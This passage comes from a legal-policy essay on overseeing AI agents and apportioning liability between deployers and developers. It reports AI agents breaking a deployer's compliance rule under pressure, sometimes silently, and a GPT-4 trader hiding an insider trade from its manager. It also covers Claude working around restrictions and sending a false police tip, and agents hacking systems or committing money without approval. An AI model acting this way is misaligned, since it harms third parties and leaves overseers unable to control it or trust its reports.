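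Planted errors can help with both problems. Airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A deployer could add a few false refunds to each day's queue and cancel any the approver lets through. It could also require approval for fewer actions, so approvers have time to look at the ones that could do the most damage.

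### Why agents break rules

An agent can also ignore a rule in its deployer's instructions. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this with twelve language models. Each played "Penny", a purchasing assistant in an imaginary company's Slack workspace, and had to choose one of five toner cartridge vendors. Penny's instructions emphasized cost and delivery time. They also mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000, which in its strictest wording required a vendor with a particular environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

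The researchers then varied the wording of the rule, the size of the fine and the pressure from managers and coworkers. Overall, the models chose a certified vendor between 43.5 and 89.5 percent of the time. When the rule was a direct command and nobody mentioned a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

Mentioning a small fine that was unlikely to be enforced made several models comply less often. Compliance fell from 100 percent to 34 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48 percent for Google's Gemma 4, though five models still complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues think the fine turned the rule into a calculation of costs and benefits, much as parents at some daycare centers picked up their children later once the centers charged for lateness. Permission from managers to make an exception, a board policy on costs and an employee's deadline also each led to many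 failures.

The percentages include some lawful choices that the study counted as noncompliance. In one version, the instructions described the rule as optional, so choosing an uncertified vendor broke no law. The purchases were imaginary. Ten of the models have downloadable weights, and the other two are not among the strongest models available in late 2026. The comparison between conditions is more reliable than the overall rates, and it supports Blanche's view that an instruction to follow the law doesn't show that a program is effective.

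A trial that used only the direct command would have found almost nothing wrong with Gemini 3 Flash, so a deployer's planted cases have to include an impatient manager, a tight budget and a rule that seems to have little consequence if broken. Neither standard benchmarks nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply, so a deployer that relied on the developers' general assurances would have had little basis for choosing a model.

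In 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning included the rule before the model broke it. A reviewer who read that reasoning, or software that searched it for the rule, could have flagged most of these purchases. A company that logs the purchase but not the reasoning loses this way of detecting violations.

The remaining violations were silent, meaning the model never mentioned the rule. The silent share ranged from 1.6 to 7.4 percent of a model's violations, and the two models with the highest shares were among the four most compliant. A model with the best compliance in the study and the highest silent share would silently break the rule in about 0.8 percent of its decisions, compared with about 0.9 percent for a model with the worst compliance and the lowest silent share. A deployer that switched to a more compliant model might therefore still need checks that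 don't depend on what the agent writes, such as comparing each purchase with the list of certified vendors.

A 2024 study cited by Okamoto and colleagues gives another reason for such checks. In it, GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure to perform, made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasons from its manager.

### Unintended actions at Anthropic

Even a developer that monitors its own agents can be late to discover their unintended actions. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

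In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which treated it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case in October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic was both developer and deployer here, and few companies know more about monitoring these models. Its experience suggests that investigators should measure how long a company took to discover a harmful action, as well as how long it took to review alerts. A company can review every alert within minutes and still take two months to discover an action that set off no alert.

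Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. By the measures in the table, this counts in its favor because it made the change after a near miss. The suspension also restricts access, so it works even when nobody is monitoring.

A court may soon have to judge OpenAI's monitoring. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the company on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and made misleading public statements about safety.

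### Standards and outside audits

An investigator could also compare a company's oversight program with a published standard, such as the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The framework organizes the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Because it includes measurement, it is useful for judging whether a program is well designed. But it sets no minimum results, so Firm A and Firm B could both claim to follow it. Okamoto and colleagues add that such frameworks were meant for AI whose output people review, and that they rest on the assumption that an agent's limits stay fixed after deployment. In their experiment, a single note from a manager could change how the agent behaved.

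ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also published in 2023, covers the system a company uses to manage its AI. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets it, so compliance is easier to verify than a claim to follow the NIST framework. The certificate applies to the management system and does not show that a particular agent is safe or that its approvers pay attention. It could help a deployer show that it had assigned responsibilities and planned its reviews, but the deployer would still need records like Firm A's to show that the reviews worked.

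The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, may eventually provide a more demanding test. Smalley says it calls for rigorous internal controls so that companies can make sure their technology works as planned and quickly find and fix problems. Blanche's memo treats the accord as informative, according to Robinson, but the accord's commitments are voluntary.

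Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply. Their reports will be much more useful to a court if they plant test cases and sample past decisions than if they only review policies. The agreement also covers only these six large companies. A deployer like PocketOS would have no comparable audit of its own oversight, so a court dividing a loss between deployer and developer might have a professional report on the developer but only raw logs from the deployer.

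## How should blame be divided when deployer, developer or both fell short?

Suppose a small cold-storage company uses an AI agent to run the refrigeration in its warehouse. Early one Saturday the agent switches off the cooling in one room, and frozen seafood worth $900,000 spoils. The importer that owned the seafood sues the warehouse company (the deployer) and the company that built the agent (the developer). Because the loss is physical damage to goods, the rule against recovering purely economic loss doesn't block the claim.

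A court dividing the blame needs to know who controlled the safeguard that failed and what each company knew beforehand. It should ask whether the developer's tools and warnings made it feasible to oversee the agent, and whether the developer could foresee that deployers would neglect oversight. It should also ask whether adequate oversight would have saved the seafood, because a failure that made no difference should not affect how blame is divided.

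### Neither company fell short

Suppose the agent restarted a compressor after a brief power cut, using a sequence that had never caused trouble, and the compressor burned out. The developer had tested the agent on thousands of simulated power cuts and had warned customers about every risk it knew of. The deployer's night staff answered the alarm within ten minutes but could not find a replacement or another cold room in time.

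Every safeguard worked, and better oversight would not have saved the seafood. Neither the deployer nor the developer is at fault under negligence law, so the importer or its insurer bears the loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm third parties. If such accidents prove common, legislatures may prefer to make one of the companies strictly liable. Because both companies handled oversight well, the choice between them should depend on which can better reduce or insure the remaining risk.

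### Only the deployer fell short

Suppose the agent switched off the cooling to meet an energy target. The developer knew from testing that this could happen. It warned customers on the first page of the setup guide, had the agent ask for approval before any shutdown, and set alarms to go to a phone. The deployer turned off the approval step because it was a nuisance and redirected the alarms to a mailbox that nobody read on weekends. The seafood would have survived if someone had restarted the cooling within six hours.

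The deployer controlled both safeguards, knew the risk and had good tools. Either safeguard would have prevented the loss, so the deployer should bear all the blame that the importer doesn't.

If the seafood had spoiled in 20 minutes and the nearest technician lived an hour away, reading the alarms would not have saved it. The court should then ignore the deployer's failure to read them, however bad it looks, and blame the deployer only for turning off the approval step. The deployer might reply that its staff approved everything and would have approved this shutdown too. The court should reject that argument and ask what a competent reviewer would have done, because otherwise a company could escape liability by proving that its own reviewers were incompetent.

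The developer would be more to blame if its own data showed that 60 percent of customers turned off the approval step within a month. It could then have foreseen the neglect and kept the step compulsory for long shutdowns. If it did nothing, it would also have fallen short.

### Only the developer fell short

Suppose instead that the deployer left the approval step on and had a supervisor on duty all night. A faulty update froze the temperature display and let the agent shut down the cooling without approval. Six other warehouses had reported the problem that month, but the developer had told nobody. The supervisor checked the screen every half hour and saw a normal reading each time.

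The developer should bear the blame because it controlled the failed safeguard and was the only company that knew about the fault. The deployer could not have prevented the loss by watching the screen more closely. It may have skipped its annual training or never written an incident plan, and those gaps might concern a regulator, but they did not cause the seafood to spoil.

A careful court would still ask whether the deployer had safeguards that didn't depend on the agent. A separate thermometer with its own alarm costs very little compared with $900,000 of seafood. If a reasonable warehouse would have had one, the deployer was careless too.

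### Both fell short

The rest of this example uses the version in which the developer knew about the shutdowns but mentioned them only on page 40 of the manual, and shipped the product with the approval step switched off. The deployer never switched that step on, and the alarms went to the unread mailbox. The importer had packed its own temperature alarms with the seafood but had let the batteries run down.

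Any one of the three could have prevented the loss by taking care, so they all caused it, and causation alone cannot determine their percentages. The Restatement on apportionment directs courts to consider the nature of each party's conduct, including its awareness of the risk, and how strongly that conduct is connected to the harm. The deployer had the last good chance to save the seafood. The developer knew more about the danger and could have protected every customer by changing one default setting. No formula determines the shares, and Colorado's relative-fault rule doesn't provide one. A jury might reasonably assign 50 percent to the deployer, 40 percent to the developer and 10 percent to the importer, but another might reverse the deployer's and developer's shares.

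Sometimes either company's failure would also have been enough on its own to cause the harm. Suppose the developer's alarm was broken and sent nothing, and nobody at the deployer would have read an alert anyway. Each company can argue that its own failure made no difference, as when a car's brakes are broken but the driver never touches the pedal. If a court accepted both arguments, neither company would pay, although the seafood would have been safe if both had done their jobs. The court should therefore ask whether each company's failure would have mattered if the other had been careful, so that neither can excuse its own neglect by pointing to the other's.

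### The Uber and Tesla crashes

Some of the best-documented disputes between a human supervisor and the maker of an automated system concern cars. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone.

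The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not decide liability, reported in November 2019 that the car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The cars had cameras facing their operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage.

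The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, and also criticized Herzberg's crossing and the state's oversight. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, so no jury divided the fault. Because Uber was both developer and deployer, a jury would have been comparing the company's fault with that of its own employee.

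In August 2025 a federal jury assigned Tesla 33 percent of the responsibility for a fatal crash and assigned the rest to the driver, George McGee, who in this case is comparable to a deployer. McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Claims Journal reports that he bent down to look for his dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

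Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla owes $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's 33 percent share of about $129 million in compensation. The jury assigned the driver twice as much blame as Tesla, but punitive damages raised Tesla's bill to nearly six times its share of the compensation. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, while McGee settled separately.

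The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed in July to support Tesla, the plaintiffs said the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. The brief argues that these features were not standard in 2019, that extra automatic braking could cause other crashes, and that no car then on sale would have prevented this one. It also points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the safety features.

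Those arguments concern feasibility and causation, and the one about the accelerator is the strongest. If a driver has overridden the system, the plaintiffs must show that the missing features would still have kept him attentive or stopped the car. The brief is weaker on foreseeability, because Tesla could predict that some drivers would stop paying attention on roads the car usually handled well, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

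Advertising can add to that risk, because a developer that relies on its warnings should expect a court to consider its advertisements too. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) describes a suit over a driver who died in 2023 when his Tesla hit a fire truck in California, about 12 minutes after he engaged Autopilot. Tesla argued that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. The plaintiffs argued that the company's marketing had persuaded him the car would drive itself. The judge considered the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading and allowed the case to go to a jury, but Tesla settled in September 2026.

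### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez's conviction illustrates a concern the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, although a light on the control panel had led them to believe an open valve was closed.

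The warehouse supervisor with the frozen display is in the same position. A company can be too, if its contract makes it responsible for "human oversight" of an agent that acts faster than anyone can read. A developer could even add an approval button mainly to shift blame to whoever presses it.

But some supervisors could have prevented the harm. Vasquez probably would have had time to react if she had been watching, and McGee had his foot on the accelerator. If human supervisors never bore any blame, deployers would have less reason to pay for careful ones. The objection is also weaker in civil law, because an employer normally has to pay for its employee's negligence. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to her employer.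 The court added the two shares and held the employer responsible for 64 percent.

That answer doesn't help a driver who has no employer to pay for him or a small deployer that is held liable for oversight it could not perform, and it doesn't apply to criminal convictions. Elish's objection is best treated as a limit on blame. An overseer should be blamed only to the extent that they had the time, information and authority to stop the harm. The NTSB's finding about Vasquez meets that test in part, but it leaves plenty of blame for the company that put her alone in the car and rarely checked on her.

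It is less clear how jurors would treat human overseers without such guidance. Nguyen and colleagues cite one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

### Reading the blame from the log

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes dividing liability using the interaction log. This is a time-stamped record of the user's instructions and approvals and the agent's reasoning and actions. Yao's "user" is roughly the deployer in this example.

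A court would classify the harmful step, not the whole incident, by checking four things in the log:

- whether a person had set an overall goal
- whether the agent's recorded subgoals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step
- whether the step was within the agent's stated abilities and permissions
- whether it crossed a high-risk boundary, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting a third party, without confirmation

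Yao distinguishes three types of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls every step, and ordinary product liability applies. In collaborative planning, either the agent chooses how to reach a person's goal or the person carries out the agent's advice. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

In Yao's main example of an agent choosing the means, from March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had approved the goal but not the payment. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client chooses the result but not the method and is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. The companies that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or confirmation might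 therefore be liable. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to spend money.

When a person follows an agent's advice, Yao would look at what the product showed them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. If a product presents invented cases as real and hides any sign of uncertainty, its developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If the product clearly tells lawyers to check every citation and they don't, the lawyers are mostly at fault.

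For an agent that drifts from its task, Yao borrows the old rule that an employer isn't vicariously liable for an employee who is on a "frolic" of his own. The user would no longer be vicariously liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for designing an agent that could abandon its task without checking.

Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent should ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show how reliable its advice is, and regularly check that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or deployer that controls the logging should keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If those records are missing, the court could presume they would have counted against that company, or shift the burden of proof to it.

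In the seafood case, the log would show that the shutdown served a legitimate goal, lowering electricity bills. The agent had permission to control the cooling, but it put a third party's goods at risk without confirmation. Under Yao's method, the developer's missing approval step is a serious fault. The case where the deployer turned the step off is different, because Yao treats an informed and specific waiver as a reason to increase the user's share.

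The method is less reliable on the deployer's side. A log of the agent's actions may not show that nobody read its alarms, so the court would also need the mailbox records. The contractor analogy could even reward poor oversight, because a deployer that specifies and approves each step looks like an employer, while one that only says "cut the bill" and leaves the agent unsupervised looks like a contractor's client. If an agent drifts for a week while its deployer ignores forty alarms, the deployer should still be liable for its own negligence, even if it is no longer vicariously liable. Courts could avoid both problems by using Yao's questions to find the step that went wrong and then applying ordinary negligence to everyone who could have stopped it.

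Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against real judgments and that people may get used to clicking through confirmations. The framework also identifies who should be liable but gives no method for dividing liability into percentages.

### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, look more closely at how the developer built the agent. They would use a system's goals as evidence of what its makers intended, its predictions as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safety features as evidence of how careful they were. They don't want to make AI a legal person.

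A court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI agents involved, with arrows for commands, design choices and other influences. It would rate each arrow heavy, moderate or light according to the three kinds of evidence. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent sends out other agents that copy protected material. The developer had prioritized fast data collection over legal compliance. Its tests had predicted the copying, and the agent's log contained a warning about it. The only safeguard was an easily bypassed list of blocked sites. On these facts, Mukherjee and Chang rate the developer's arrow heavy.

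The user's rating depends on what they knew. A user who made an ordinary request and could not see the extra agents gets a light rating, but one who told the agent to bypass a competitor's access controls gets a heavy one. This approach fits well with the questions about knowledge and feasible oversight. A deployer that never learned about the shutdowns because the warning was on page 40 deserves less blame than one that read the warning and ignored it.

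Using a company's own predictions against it could discourage testing, the same problem that arises with tests of human reviewers. Mukherjee and Chang partly answer this with *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a court found tugboat owners at fault for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most of the industry lacked them too. A developer that avoids testing may be negligent for that reason alone. A developer whose system has already produced a warning that nobody acts on is in an even weaker position than the tugboat owners.

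The graph has two larger limits. Mukherjee and Chang say they don't address whether a fault caused the harm. A court could give a heavy rating to an untested safety filter that had nothing to do with the accident, so it would have to exclude such faults before rating the rest. The ratings also don't translate into shares. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a court could use a scale from 1 to 5 instead. Scores of 5 for the deployer, 4 for the developer and 1 for the importer would give shares of 50, 40 and 10 percent. But the method doesn't establish that a 4 is four times as bad as a 1, so the scores would make the jury's judgment easier to explain but no more precise.

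### What fifteen points are worth

Such imprecision matters because a small change in shares can shift a lot of money. Suppose the jury assigns those shares of the $900,000 loss. The importer's own fault reduces its claim to $810,000. The deployer owes $450,000 of that but can pay only $100,000, so the amount the importer collects depends on who bears the $350,000 shortfall.

| Rule | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Importer collects |
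|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | $100,000 | $360,000 | $460,000 |
| Shortfall divided between the developer and the importer | $100,000 | $640,000 | $740,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $710,000 | $810,000 |

With separate shares, the importer loses the $350,000 that the deployer cannot pay, while under joint and several liability the developer covers it. The rule in the middle row divides that loss between the remaining parties in proportion to their fault, here four to one. Nguyen and colleagues cite the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law, and several state laws that work this way.

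Many states combine the first and last rules by making a defendant jointly liable only if its share reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 50 percent, the deployer meets it, but that doesn't help the importer because the deployer has no more money. The developer, at 40 percent, owes only $360,000.

Now suppose the importer's lawyer finds an email showing that the developer knew most customers left the approval step off. The jury moves 15 percentage points of the blame from the deployer to the developer.

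| Rule | Developer pays at 40% | Developer pays at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | $360,000 | $495,000 |
| Joint liability from 50% | $360,000 | $710,000 |
| Shortfall divided between the developer and the importer | $640,000 | about $677,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $710,000 | $710,000 |

Under the threshold, an additional fifteen percentage points of fault raise the developer's payment by $350,000, although they account for only $135,000 of the loss. Most of the increase comes from a single point, since the developer would pay $441,000 at 49 percent and $710,000 at 50 percent. Evidence about oversight cannot establish fault that precisely. Dividing the shortfall avoids this jump, because moving from 49 to 50 percent would cost the developer only about $2,000. Where deployers often cannot pay, dividing the shortfall is therefore a better rule than a threshold. The importer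 would bear part of the shortfall, but only because it was partly at fault.

### Would jurors adjust the shares?

A threshold also gives jurors a way to help a victim. If they know that one more point of fault will make a rich developer pay all the damages, they may find a reason to add it. In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment on this with 199 American adults recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

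Each participant judged two of four invented cases involving a $100,000 loss. In one, a restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix his slow website, and it deleted the records of an electronics shop that shared his server. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. They divided it again after learning that an AI cannot legally be at fault. In the last round, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the amounts as they typed.

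About a third of the participants learned only rules without a threshold. Each of the others also learned one of four rules under which a small change in fault could have a large effect. Two of these rules made a defendant liable for the victim's whole award, one if the defendant was at fault at all and the other if the defendant was at least 51 percent at fault. The other two gave the victim nothing, one if the victim was at fault at all and the other if the victim was at least 50 percent at fault.

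Participants who learned about a threshold rarely crossed it afterward, doing so in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not learned about one. After adjusting for earlier answers, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that knowing the rule raised the probability of a result favoring the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself. The estimate for the 51 percent threshold was 6.8 points, but its interval ran from slightly below zero to nearly 15.

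The people who did cross a threshold never mentioned the money. One lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to restore the compensation, and repeated his earlier reasons. Another raised the company's share from 10 to exactly 51 percent by assuming it had promised the user his data would be safe, which was not in the facts. A judge reading only the explanations would not have spotted either adjustment.

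Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors would be unlikely to abuse joint and several liability in AI cases, and recommend it for careless deployers and users. Their experiment is too small to support much confidence about any single rule, and its online volunteers didn't hear lawyers or deliberate together. The researchers cite a 2012 study of real verdicts by Eli Best and John Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 percent of the blame in states where that would end the claim. Other differences between the states may explain this finding, but it suggests that real juries may respond to thresholds more than the volunteers did.

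The experiment also didn't test how jurors divide fault between a deployer and a developer, because the company in each case had both built and deployed the AI. The user was more like the warehouse company in the seafood example. Nguyen and colleagues leave the division between deployer and developer mostly to contracts, but no contract between the two lets the importer collect money that the deployer doesn't have.

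Its clearest finding is that when jurors had to reassign blame they had placed on the AI itself, they usually did not give all of it to the company. Thirty-six percent of participants had blamed the AI in at least one case, for a total of 97 judgments. In 71 of those, some of the AI's share went to the user, the victim or both. Part of this was rescaling, where participants increased everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 judgments the user or victim received more than a proportional increase would have given them.

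Three participants show the range. Each had first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One gave the AI's entire share to the company, and another spread it among the others in proportion to their shares. The third raised the victim to 25 percent and the user to 45, and lowered the company to 30. In the seafood case, a change like the third participant's would cost the importer $135,000 even if both companies could pay in full. Joint and several liability would not restore that money, because it protects victims only when a defendant cannot pay. A judge could reduce this risk by telling jurors at the start that the agent cannot be at fault, and that they should attribute its actions to whoever controlled the safeguard that failed.

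## Should statutes reward AI companies for good oversight?

Two juries can hear the same evidence about a company's oversight and divide the fault quite differently. A legislature could reduce that uncertainty by deciding in advance what legal benefit, if any, a company gets for good oversight. It could give a careful company a full defense, presume that the company took reasonable care, lower its penalty, or give it no benefit. Existing laws and recent proposals include all four approaches, and several treat deployers and developers very differently.

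### The UK's procedures defenses

Under the UK Bribery Act 2010, a company commits a crime if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business. The company has a full defense if it proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Government guidance sets out six principles for such procedures, including risk assessment, training and regular review.

Few companies have tested the defense in court. Standard Bank signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2015, and Sweett Group, a construction consultancy, pleaded guilty the same year. Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, went to trial. Its managing director had paid about £10,000 in bribes to win contracts worth about £6 million. A new chief executive found out in 2014 and blocked a further payment. The company dismissed the managing director and went to the police.

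Prosecutors charged the company anyway. Skansen argued that a small firm in one open-plan office did not need elaborate procedures, and pointed to its payment controls, its general policy of honesty and the anti-bribery clauses in its contracts. A jury convicted it in 2018. By then Skansen had stopped trading and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

English juries don't give reasons, so the Skansen verdict did not show other companies what would have been adequate. No reported acquittal was based on the defense from 2011, when the Bribery Act took effect, to the end of 2025. The defense may still be useful, because prosecutors may have dropped the cases in which it looked strong. But Skansen's experience gives small companies less reason to report themselves.

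The UK has since extended the approach to fraud. A large organization is guilty of an offense if a person associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless it proves that its prevention procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances (Slabe, 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*). The offense took effect in September 2025, so it has little record in court.

Both offenses require a person to have committed the bribery or fraud, so neither covers an AI agent that acts without human direction. The defenses protect a company only from conviction, so victims can still sue it for damages.

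### Texas's law and Colorado's repealed act

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to do certain things, such as discriminate unlawfully or encourage people to commit crimes. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through user feedback, testing or following state agencies' guidelines. Discovering the violation through an internal review also protects the company, provided the company substantially complies with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a similar one. A company is also not liable just because somebody else used its system for a prohibited purpose, which mainly helps developers.

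This defense rewards a company for finding a problem, which a court can verify more easily than it can judge the quality of a whole program. But the act also presumes that every defendant took reasonable care, even a company with no oversight at all, so the presumption does not reward oversight. Because the main prohibitions require intent, the act largely does not cover an agent that deletes a database by mistake.

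Colorado's 2024 act required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that ran a risk management program, assessed its systems' effects and gave the required notices was presumed to have taken that care, though the attorney general could rebut the presumption. The act also had a defense for companies that followed a recognized framework and found a violation through feedback, testing or internal review. Unlike the Texas defense, it also required the company to fix the violation.

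Because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, no court applied the presumption or the defense. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the affirmative defenses among the parts the legislature removed. The law firm welcomes clear rules in place of "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks". Until the end of 2029, the new law gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before they face civil penalties. Any company gets that period, but one that monitors its systems is more likely to be able to use it.

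Safe harbors can also cover private lawsuits. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defense to some data-breach lawsuits if their security programs reasonably conform to a recognized framework. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some states' AI proposals would offer similar protection for following NIST's AI framework, while others would make developers and deployers jointly liable.

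A safe harbor can also shift losses between the developer and the deployer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers that publish technical documentation from some civil suits over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. A doctor could then bear more of the loss because the developer had published documentation, even if the doctor's oversight was no worse than before.

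### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025, and it remains a bill. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so the car rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion could claim even without property damage. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the bill would also apply to new lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law.

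Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. It would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if it had "exercised all possible care". Good testing could therefore defeat a negligence claim but not a claim over a defect the tests had missed. A system that violated a relevant safety regulation would count as defective, whereas compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favor. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary from the sponsors, emphasizes that the bill prescribes no particular safety steps and relies on the threat of liability.

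Deployers would be liable under the bill only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and careless supervision is neither. Suppose the warehouse company in the seafood example turned off an approval step that the developer had made optional. That would probably not be a substantial modification, because the bill excludes changes that the developer authorized or could reasonably have anticipated. Ignoring the alarms would not be a substantial modification either. Good oversight therefore gives a deployer no extra protection from liability, because the bill already protects it when its oversight is bad.

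If the developer had also designed the agent carefully and given good warnings, the seafood's owner might not be able to recover from anyone under the bill. The owner could still try a negligence claim under state law, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, but the warehouse company would probably argue that they conflict here.

A court would have to dismiss a deployer that had not modified or misused the system if the developer was in the case and could pay. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable for everything the developer would have owed. A dental practice that supervised its scheduling agent perfectly could then have to pay for a design flaw it had no way to detect. It could seek reimbursement only from a developer that couldn't pay. Deployers would have a strong reason to check their suppliers' finances and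 insurance, which would favor large developers over new ones.

The bill is unclear about how much each company owes when both are liable. Each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused, but joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for the whole loss. Suppose each company caused half of a $900,000 loss and the deployer can pay only $100,000. The victim would collect $550,000 if the developer owed only its own half, or the full $900,000 if the developer had to cover the shortfall.

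A March 2026 draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would also allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Unlike the AI LEAD Act, the draft would broadly override state AI rules.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act in the fall of 2026, after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Reports differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that they had, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they planned to.

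The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to address cases where an agent hacks a system by itself, without any person intending it. According to the Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. A developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, so good oversight would in effect be a full defense. A developer that should have discovered the danger by testing could not use ignorance as a defense.

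Operators, who are roughly the deployers, would face a different test. 葉 describes them as liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage, while Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the test as reckless deployment. Under a knowledge test, a deployer that never reads its agent's logs is harder to convict than one that reads them and does nothing. If recklessness is enough, ignoring the logs could itself be evidence against the deployer.

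The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help a customer whose orders an agent wrongly cancelled while using authorized access.

### Proposals that hold careful developers liable

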